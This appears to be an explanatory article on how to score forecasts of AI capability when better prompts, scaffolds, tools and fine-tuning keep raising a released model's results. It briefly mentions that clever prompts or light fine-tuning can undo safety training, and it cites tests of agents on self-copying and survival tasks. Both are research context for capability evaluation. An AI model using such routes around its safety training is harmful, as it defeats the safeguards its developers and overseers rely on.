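# Scoring predictions of AI capability when better testing keeps finding more after release

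## What does a prediction about an AI model's abilities claim, and what counts as the outcome?

A capability forecast is a prediction about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do, usually with a probability and a date. Marking it right or wrong is harder than marking an election forecast, because an AI model has no single official result. Its score depends on how the testers set it up, and people often find better setups months after release. A prediction that looked wrong in June can therefore look right in December, even though the model itself has not changed.

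### How developers make, release and test a model

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into small pieces called tokens, and scores every token that might come next. Ordinary software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Models of the same design differ in their weights, the numbers that training sets.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a series of stages. During pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks, either by giving it good answers to imitate or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others.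 The developer can then leave the weights unchanged, or "frozen", and build software around them, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools such as a web browser, take repeated steps and manage its memory. The report also distinguishes the model from the finished product. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

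At release, developers either publish the model's weights for anyone to download or keep them and sell access over the internet. Afterwards, they collect feedback and often fine-tune the model further and release improved versions.

To find out what a model can do, testers commonly use a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GAIA, for example, has 466 tasks for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Before running five models on part of GAIA for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) had to decide many details of the test. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model alternated between planning and acting. Another made the model write a whole plan without tools, then gave the plan to a fresh run with tools. Starace allowed three attempts at every question and marked the answers with GAIA's own scorer.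 Starace had planned to switch on the models' reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering, but left it off because its cost was hard to predict.

Such a list, written out in full, is a test protocol. It specifies the model version, scaffold, tools, budget, number of attempts and marking. The budget normally includes a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write while attempting a task. Elicitation is the work of finding a protocol that gets the model to perform as well as it can. In Starace's experiment, changing the scaffold alone changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

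### Three readings of "the next model will be able to do X"

Suppose in January a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a company's next model "will be able to" score 60% on a benchmark of office tasks. This prediction could mean at least three things.

A prediction that a model will score 60% can mean three things. The release-day reading is that the model will score 60% under one named protocol on the day it comes out. The deadline reading is that somebody will get 60% out of it by a given date, using any protocol. The effort reading is that the model could reach 60% if a team spent a stated amount of work, time and money on it, whether or not any team does.

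A little notation keeps these apart. Write S(m, P, d) for the average result that model m gets when testers run protocol P on date d. This is measured capability. The date belongs in the formula because a protocol may include a live web search, and because a company can change the model behind an unchanged name. The release-day reading, with d₀ for the day of release and s for the target score, is then

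S(m, P, d₀) ≥ s

For the deadline reading, take the best result among all the protocols that people have actually run by date t:

Best(m, t) = the maximum of S(m, P, d) over every run with d ≤ t

and the claim is that Best(m, t) ≥ s. Attainable capability, which the effort reading is about, takes the maximum over protocols that nobody may have tried yet:

A(m, E) = the maximum of S(m, P, d) over every protocol P that costs no more than E

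Here the forecast claims that A(m, E) ≥ s. The elicitation gap is the difference between A(m, E) and whatever a particular test measured. Best(m, t) cannot fall as t moves later, and A(m, E) cannot fall as E grows. A one-line prompt takes almost no effort to copy but may have taken weeks to find, so a forecaster has to state whether E includes the work of finding it.

Suppose, continuing the example with invented numbers, that the company releases the model in June and reports 52%. In September an outside team gets 63% from the same weights by writing a better scaffold and spending $5,000. The release-day forecast was wrong. The deadline forecast was wrong if the deadline fell in August and right if it fell in December. An effort forecast with a limit of $10,000 was right, and it was already right in June, although nobody had the evidence yet. If the limit was $1,000, the September result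 doesn't settle whether the forecast was right.

Published test results often omit the details needed to tell which reading of a prediction they bear on. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models. Among the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's capability that omits such settings is really a claim about one test configuration.

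### Why a success proves more than a failure

Attainable capability is a maximum, so testing can establish a lower bound on it but not an upper one. A single protocol within the effort limit that scores 60% proves that A(m, E) is at least 60%, but one that scores 52% doesn't prove that A(m, E) is below 60%. To prove that, testers would have to rule out every prompt, scaffold and tool that the budget allows, which no one can do. Repeated failure by skilled people makes the ability less likely but never excludes it. According to Starace, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds for this reason.

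Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what somebody does on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference with a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He gets them wrong in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in which a base model cannot answer in the format one psychological test requires, but the probabilities it gives to the alternative answers show the relevant competence.

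Success is also evidence of an ability only under certain conditions. A program that picked words at random would occasionally produce a correct answer to anything, as Harding and Sharadin point out, and nobody would credit it with abilities. A single failure is no better as evidence, because a model may miss one item through a random slip, an ambiguous question or marking software that misreads the answer, all of which *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists as false signals. So the asymmetry holds for results over many tasks, and only where the model has done the task itself rather than memorised the answers.

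### What it means for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, both philosophers, try to define exactly what "able" means here. They think most practitioners already hold a rough theory that a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt, scaffold and sampling method. This is close to attainable capability without the effort limit. They find the theory too generous because it counts coincidental successes as abilities. For example, if a user instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct answer without doing the addition.

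Their remedy is to say that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to. A model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which makes no claim about minds. To test for this, they check that the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24 in "what is 23 + 34", but not when the change is irrelevant, such as rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 fails this test because its output stays at 57 when the numbers change. An evaluator would exclude such non-attempts, measure success on the rest, repeat this under several sets of conditions, and credit the model with the ability if any one set gives reliable success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* adopts this definition for practical testing.

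Developers use human preferences to fine-tune models to decline harmful requests, yet clever prompts still get harmful text out of them, and a little further fine-tuning can undo the training. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this happens because the training changes how often a model tries to produce harmful text, but not how well it does when it tries.

They also raise an objection to their own account. Suppose the safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the model had lost the ability, but the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the same objection to conditional theories of human ability in the 1960s. The proposed repair is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead to X, where "available" means roughly that the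 model has a fair probability of taking that action.

A forecaster who states the effort limit E doesn't need to settle what it means for a model to try. The perfectly trained model's attainable capability for hate speech is zero if E covers only prompting, but it may be high if E also covers fine-tuning. These statements can both be true.

A more serious rival drops the idea of a maximum. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every benchmark score already rests on some theory of capability, normally one that nobody has stated. They write the score on an item as

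φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on item i, s(xᵢ) is the shift that comes from the wording of the question, r(h) the shift from settings such as the randomness of sampling, g(c) the shift from context such as the system's standing instructions, and εᵢ random noise. (This s is a function and has nothing to do with the target score above.) In their worked case they assume that the shifts from wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of putting the question. Ability is then an average. If three natural phrasings gave scores of 50, 60 and 70, the average view would report 60 and the best-case view 70, and a prompt that lifts the score would count as a favourable shift that reveals no extra ability.

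Jo and Wilson do not claim that any one theory is correct, and forecasting supports their caution because different questions need different measures. What ordinary users will get from a model depends on its average performance, but whether a determined team could use it to break into a computer network depends on its best performance, since the team will keep the prompt that works and discard the others.

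### Same model or a new one?

All three readings refer to model m, but after release it is not always obvious what counts as m. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights. They treat everything else, even the software that splits text into tokens, as part of the test conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention and choose it because it fits how testers work.

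By that convention, putting a new scaffold around frozen weights does not create a new model, so a higher score is evidence about the old one. But Harding and Sharadin think it is fair to speak of a new model when a scaffold chains many model calls together in complex ways. A forecast about a product such as ChatGPT also differs from a forecast about the model inside it, because the product includes its scaffold.

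When an outsider fine-tunes a model, its weights change, so strictly the result is a second model. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. But they add that if very little computation is enough to bring out an ability, the original model probably had it already, and that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability was to elicit.

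European regulators use a different threshold, under which an outsider who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its provider's duties under the European Union's AI Act only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This threshold comes from guidelines that are not legally binding and are meant to determine who owes the regulator documentation. It is far too high for testing whether a model already had an ability, because that much training could teach it many new ones. A forecaster who wants to count fine-tuning as elicitation needs a much lower cap on training computation.

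Definitions of "the same model" differ most over updates by the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines as treating any later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes. If a model is defined by its weights, each update is a new model. This definition is better for forecasting because an update can add abilities through training. When it does, a higher score for the updated version is not evidence that testers missed something in the old one.

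An undated model name can hide a change of version, because some companies let it point to whichever version is current. Starace requested dated versions where they existed, but could not do so for a preview model from Google, and recorded this as a risk to anyone repeating the experiment. In the example above, the outside team's 63% in September is evidence about the June model only if the name still pointed to the same weights.

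### From outcome to score

Once somebody has decided the outcome, the usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all of a forecaster's predictions. Lower is better. The January forecast of 70% earns

(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the verdict is "yes", and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is "no".

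A person who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The forecaster did worse than that if the outcome is based on the company's 52% in June, and much better if it is based on the outside team's 63% in September. A forecaster's track record is their scores over many settled predictions. Which of these two scores goes into it depends on the scoring date, the day whose best available evidence decides the outcome.

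## How can a model's results improve after it has been released?

In the invented example, an outside team raised the June model's score from 52% to 63% by writing a better scaffold. There are other ways to raise a score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques published by the end of 2023 and sorted them into five types. Some give the model tools, such as a web browser. Prompting techniques change only the text the model receives. Scaffolds organise a longer piece of work, often by passing text between several copies of the model. In solution selection, the model produces many answers and a further step picks one. Data generation produces more or better examples for fine-tuning.

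Davidson and colleagues call all of these "post-training enhancements" because they come after the first, expensive stage of training. They can still come before release. For example, developers now routinely fine-tune models to follow instructions before selling access to them, so a technique that improved an older model's results after release can already be included in a newer model's score at release.

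### Putting different gains on one scale

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz may be very different achievements. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues ask how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. Take a model trained with computation C, and measure its score with the enhancement. Then estimate C′, the computation that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

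CEG = C′ / C

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses other researchers' published results instead of new experiments, so it often gives only a lower bound on how much a technique helps. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that was fine-tuned to use a calculator and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on those benchmarks learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

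Where no such comparison existed, they sometimes assumed that a score rises by a fixed number of points, b, each time training computation grows tenfold. An enhancement that adds Δ points is then worth

CEG = 10^(Δ/b)

The measure can mislead when b is small. Ten extra points convert to a factor of 10 if b is 10, but to a factor of 100,000 if b is 2, so a huge gain may mean only that more training computation hardly helps on that benchmark. One of their estimates, for a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, was 1.2 million, and they took such figures as a sign that the formula had broken down.

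They found that most of the techniques improved results as much as using more than 5 times the training computation would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. The fine-tuning these techniques required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, not counting the researchers' labour or the extra cost of running the model afterwards. The table gives one example of each type.

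| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | about 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
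| Solution selection | A second model rates 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data generation | The model writes its own coding exercises | over 22 on a programming benchmark | about 0.04% | 1 |

These numbers are for techniques from 2020 to 2023, used on the models of that time. Davidson and colleagues warn that the researchers whose results they used may have picked benchmarks that made their own methods look better. When Davidson's team repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it found smaller gains.

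### Tools

Without tools, a language model has only its weights and the text in front of it, so it cannot look up a fact that its training missed, and it does arithmetic by predicting digits. A tool does the part of a task that the model does badly, so the gain depends on whether the task has such a part. Toolformer improved greatly at mathematics when it had a calculator, but showed no significant improvement at translation when it had a translation system.

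Toolformer built on GPT-J, a model from 2021, and came out in 2023, so this gain arrived about two years after the original model. OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a web browser, in 2021, a year after GPT-3. Its researchers recorded about 6,200 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser and fine-tuned the model on them, using roughly 0.01% of the original training computation. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether answers are true, browsing combined with picking the best of several answers helped a small version of the model more than a 220-fold increase in training computation did.

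The Toolformer and WebGPT projects both changed the model's weights, because the models had to learn how to call the tools. The results were therefore new models, by the convention that identifies a model with its weights. Later models could often use a new tool with no further training. In 2023 work that Davidson and colleagues describe, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a robot that handles liquids. Given a one-line request to synthesise ibuprofen, the system could look up a procedure and write the code for the robot. A case like this has no compute-equivalent gain, because a language model without tools cannot perform the task, however long it is trained. A forecaster who predicts success at laboratory work has to say which equipment the model may use, or the prediction has no definite outcome.

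### Prompts

Any user can change the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. One early method was to put a few solved examples before the question. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights did better with examples than the 175-billion-weight version did without them. On two other benchmarks, adding examples helped only about as much as doubling the training computation.

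The best-known method is to ask the model to reason step by step. A model that must answer immediately can do very little computation between the question and the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, they serve as working memory, because each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions, with their reasoning, into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this helped the version with 62 billion weights more than making it nine times larger would have. Smaller models generally benefited less. The answers were also longer and cost up to ten times as much to produce.

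The idea required no new technology, and people developed it in stages. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". Within about a year of Wei and colleagues' paper, other teams had improved on it, one by having the model make a plan first and another by having it ask itself follow-up questions. Each improvement showed more of what existing models could have done earlier.

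This prompt is now mostly obsolete as a way to get more from a released model, because developers train models to write out such steps unprompted. Leaving this reasoning mode off, as Starace did, removes much of the benefit that people once needed a prompt to get.

### Scaffolds

A single exchange of text works for a question with a short answer, but not for a task that has many parts or one where the first attempt usually fails. A scaffold can help with these tasks by keeping a list of unfinished sub-tasks, storing notes, running the model's code and returning the error messages to the model.

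Reflexion, one of the scaffolds in Davidson and colleagues' review, prompts GPT-4 with its last attempt and the result, has it describe how it could have done better, and adds the reply to the prompt for the next attempt. LATS goes further by having the model propose several actions at each point in a task, estimating how promising each one is from the model's own judgment and from test results, and exploring the better branches. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, than GPT-4 with a basic prompt, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computation to train. LATS tried five actions at each of eight levels of its search and called the model twice per action, once to act and once to reflect, for a total of 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls instead of one.

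A scaffold can also grow while the model inside it stays frozen. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, writes a short program for each skill it acquires and saves it in a library. Later programs call earlier ones. After many hours of play, the system can do things it could not do at the start, and the entire difference is in files outside the model's weights. Anyone testing such a system has to state whether the library starts empty, because a full one contains the results of earlier work.

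Scaffolds can appear soon after a model's release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by April the most popular new project on the code-sharing site GitHub was AutoGPT, which has the model generate, rank and carry out its own sub-tasks. But a scaffold's popularity doesn't prove that it improves results. That year, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on tasks related to surviving and copying themselves without human help. The agents generally managed the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system, but none managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. Measuring what a scaffold adds requires controlled comparisons like Starace's, which keep the model and the tasks the same.

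### Many attempts and a way to choose

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a model that usually fails may sometimes succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a single attempt will almost always fail, but a hundred attempts will include at least one success 87% of the time. This improves the model's score only if a person or program can identify the successful attempt.

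The simplest way to choose among a model's solutions is a majority vote. If fifty solutions end in "5" and twenty in "4", the system submits "5". This works even when most of the solutions are wrong, provided that the wrong ones have different answers. In programming, the system can run each candidate on test cases. In 2022, AlphaCode generated thousands of programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. A small version with a million samples outperformed a version that had taken about 100 times as much computation to train but drew only a thousand samples.

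When no tests exist to check a model's answers, a second model can rate them. In 2021, a year after GPT-3 appeared, Cobbe and colleagues had a GPT-3 model attempt 7,500 mathematics problems many times, then fine-tuned a copy to predict which solutions were correct. For each new problem, the original model wrote 100 solutions and the copy picked one. With this method, a model with 6 billion weights outperformed one with 175 billion that answered directly. The fine-tuning took little compute, but each answer now took 200 times as much as before because the system had to write and rate 100 solutions.

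All of these methods choose among finished attempts. A system can also use the judge's criticism to repair an attempt. Two researchers used this approach to get a much better result from a model that had just done badly in an independent test.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. New problems make good tests because their solutions cannot have been in a model's training data. *MathArena* (2025) therefore scores models as soon as a competition publishes its problems.

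MathArena tested models on the IMO problems of July 2025. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and picked the most promising one, which human graders then marked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% and xAI's Grok-4 scored 21.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out after the contest, later scored 38.1%. None of these scores would have won a bronze medal. The test was already fairly generous by the standards discussed earlier, since it included 32 attempts and a selection step.

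Huang and Yang got correct proofs of five of the six problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro without changing the model. They used no web search, code or other tools. Their system sends the model through a fixed series of steps:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all, and tells the model to present partial results if it cannot find a complete proof.
2. The model reviews its own solution and improves it.
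3. A fresh prompt casts the model as a strict examiner. It goes through the proof line by line and lists every problem, separating errors that break the argument from steps that merely lack justification.
4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof in the light of the list, and the system returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts a proof once it has passed the examination five times, and gives up if serious faults keep turning up.

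Part of the benefit comes from giving the model more tokens to reason with. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and Huang and Yang saw it use nearly all of them in step 1. They judged this too few for a typical Olympiad problem, where even a trivial fact may take a few thousand tokens to prove. Step 2 gives the model up to 32,768 more, and they consistently found the proofs noticeably better afterwards. MathArena's 32 attempts could not help in this way, because each one started from scratch.

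A proof must pass five examinations because the examiner is unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one examination catches a fatal error 60% of the time. If the examinations are independent, a faulty proof passes all five with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if the examiner also wrongly rejects a sound proof 10% of the time, that proof passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the system will need more rounds to accept it. Huang and Yang did not measure the real error rates. They report from experience that the examiner seldom misses a critical error but may flag gaps that a mathematician would not count as gaps.

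An accepted proof takes at least seven requests: one to write it, one to improve it and five to examine it. Seven requests use at most about 229,000 reasoning tokens, while the thirty-two attempts in the first test could use more than a million if each ran to full length. In practice most proofs needed several rounds of revision, and Huang and Yang say only that they repeated the whole procedure "some number of times", so their total may have been far higher. The comparison does suggest that how a system uses its tokens matters as well as how many it uses.

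In the first version of their paper, in July, Huang and Yang gave the model hints on two problems. The prompt suggested mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. These are standard techniques, but a contestant would have to think of them unaided, so the July version showed only three problems solved without help. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got proofs of both problems using more computation, which brought the total to five. By October 1 they had repeated the result with Grok-4 and GPT-5. All three models solved the same five problems and failed on Problem 6, although they had scored differently in MathArena's test.

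The two sets of results use slightly different scales. "Five of six" counts complete proofs, but 31.6% is not a whole number of sixths, so it must reflect partial credit or an average over several runs. Human graders marked MathArena's solutions, while Huang and Yang print the proofs in full as evidence for others to check.

A second contest gives a cleaner comparison because an outside group, MathArena, tested the model both with and without Huang and Yang's published code. MathArena ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out, so Huang and Yang could not have seen the problems when they designed the system. The model scored 57.7% on its own, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human contestants. With the code, it scored 94.5% and would have come third.

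Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 31, 2025. The first proofs came within about four months of release, in the same month as the contest, and the full result for Gemini came within about six months. Huang and Yang name the model without giving a dated version, so Google may have updated it in the meantime. An update would affect the delay since release, but not the comparison on the university contest if MathArena used one version for both runs.

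Some observers had thought a gain like this was possible. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* recalls that no model did well at first on the American olympiad in March 2025. Its author wrote at the time that available models seemed to have much of what they needed to solve certain problems, and that minor improvements could probably supply the rest. Google's Deep Think system later solved one of those problems. Near misses in a weak test can thus hint at what models could achieve, although Deep Think was a different system from the models that had come close.

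Developers have since built similar scaffolds into their products. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, leading mathematics systems such as ChatGPT-5.5 Pro combine several models in one framework. Testers get some of the benefit of a scaffold without writing one, but they cannot see how the framework works or keep it the same from month to month.

### Fine-tuning by outsiders

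Anyone who can use a model can try new prompts and scaffolds. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a developer that offers it as a service. It can also be unclear whether the extra training brings out an ability the model already had or creates a new one.

The coding exercises in the table show how few resources it can take to improve a released model. In 2022 Haluptzok and colleagues had models from the GPT-Neo family, released the year before, write programming puzzles and propose solutions. Ordinary software ran each solution to check it, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. With a hundred attempts allowed at each problem, the smallest model improved by more than the gap between it and a model 22 times its size. A related experiment, in which a small model learned from a larger one's solutions, showed how much the checking mattered. The small model's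 score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when nobody had checked the solutions, and to 38.2% when software had removed the wrong ones.

Other projects used far more computation. Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on 118 gigabytes of scientific text, keeping the mathematical notation that standard cleaning often removes. This took about 10% as much computation as the original training. On the hardest mathematics benchmark, the fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights outperformed the original PaLM with 540 billion. Much of that gain could be new learning, since the fine-tuning included a large amount of mathematics with notation that had been lost from the original training data.

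A forecaster who counts fine-tuning as elicitation could use these figures to set the cap on training computation. A cap of 1% of the computation used in the original training would allow Toolformer, WebGPT, the answer-rating model and the coding exercises, but exclude the work on PaLM. The cap cannot separate the two kinds of gain perfectly, because a small amount of training may still teach a model a narrow new skill.

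A released model can also improve by learning from a stronger one. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Orca, a model with 13 billion weights, on detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks. The method needs a better model to learn from, so it cannot improve the best model of the day. Once a stronger model appears, though, anyone can use it to teach an older one. If a forecast about a 2024 model allows fine-tuning and has a deadline in 2027, its outcome could depend on how good the models available by then are.

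Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning can add. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour the model already has. For example, the team behind the open model OLMoE Instruct raised its average score from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the original training untouched. Rewarding a model's successful attempts at a few thousand problems can also improve its mathematics more than millions of worked examples do. So few problems should not be enough to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

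Critics answer that later training also teaches specific skills. One project kept improving a model's mathematics with up to 14.3 million examples, and Interconnects accepts that later training can add new abilities. But it replies that most of the gain in such projects comes early, from a small share of the examples, as one would expect if the model already had the ability. It concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, because nobody can easily rule out that the model met it during pre-training. Both sides could be right about different skills, and the evidence so far shows more clearly that elicitation takes relatively little training than that later training rarely teaches new skills.

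### Further training by the developer

The same dispute matters most for the companies that make the models, because they can train them much further than outsiders can, and do so between releases. In December 2026, Anthropic published a comparison that shows how much this further training can change results while the first stage of training stays about equally good.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. The loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful outputs to teach the model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference probably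 comes from what happened after pretraining.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are such a case. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that their losses are nearly identical, while their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, are about 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models show a wider spread:

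| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained heavily to reason. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum. The two companies' losses can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units.

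Epoch AI designed the index so that a ten-point step means the same anywhere on the scale. When the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. By that rule, the ten points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet would be worth about a fourfold increase. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, gives a more precise rise of 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025. The best models in the world have been improving by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or about nine points in eight months. The Sonnet models gained slightly more than that with no visible improvement in pre-training.

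The index values reflect uneven elicitation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one. This makes comparisons between the companies unfair to OpenAI, but it affects comparisons among one company's models less.

Equal loss also does not prove that the three Sonnets started from the same pre-trained weights. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the idea that they did when he said, in an interview quoted by Interconnects, that most of the improvement in 3.6 and 3.7 came after pre-training and that a bigger base model was still to come.

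In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), comes close to saying that the later training was elicitation. He argues that the various methods of building AI systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On that view, the abilities of Claude 3.7 were largely present in the weights from which its later training started, and 3.5 gave a poor picture of them. Kaplan, by contrast, describes reinforcement learning as teaching. The loss figures fit both accounts, because they show only that the gain came from somewhere other than better prediction of text. They do not show how much computation the later training used, which a forecaster would need to know to judge whether the gain falls within an effort limit.

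Anthropic and OpenAI released these as separate models with different weights, so a prediction that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would reach 140 on the index should not be scored as correct just because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could count toward a prediction about the best model Anthropic would offer by February 2025. It might also count toward a prediction about what a developer could get from the same pre-trained weights, if the prediction's terms allowed that much further training.

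This pattern is specific to one period. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. When o1 and o3 came out, the loss was almost flat, so it was easy to see how much later training contributed. In 2026 pretraining and later training have been improving at once, so a higher score for a new release is weaker evidence of what testers had missed in the old one.

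## How large are the gains, and do they shrink as models improve?

Before release, developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so outsiders may have less to add afterwards. If so, a model's score on release day would stay close to the best anyone could get from it, and forecasts would be easier to judge. Several experiments test this by changing only the scaffold and keeping the model and tasks the same. Some found almost no difference in accuracy, whereas Starace found a difference of 28 percentage points.

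### GPT-4 in 2024

In March 2024, METR tried to separate the improvements a developer makes to a model from those outsiders can make, to learn how much margin a safety test should leave for later improvements. It assembled 195 tasks of 12 kinds, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game, answering GAIA questions and making rough numerical estimates without the internet. Each attempt could use 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off.

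METR ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which let the model run commands and Python code. The pre-trained model solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30%. METR then improved the scaffold for the June 2023 version in stages. It adopted OpenAI's own format for calling tools, and added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. In the final stage the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked one. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38%. The margin of error on both the 30% and the 38% was about six points, so the gain from scaffolding was not statistically significant.

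OpenAI's training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to add much capability to a model once its developer has competently trained it to work as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

The figures could be wrong in either direction. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% is probably too low and the gain from training too high. METR may also have underestimated the gains, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service and left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a tester who had started from AutoGPT would have reported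 a larger gain from better scaffolding.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming scaffolds, each tuned to its company's own models. Many engineers credit them with much of the progress in AI programming during 2025. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), a critique of METR's time horizon measurements, argued that METR had been underestimating the best systems because it tested models in a plain scaffold rather than in these. The critique now includes a correction, added after a reader pointed out that METR had already made the comparison.

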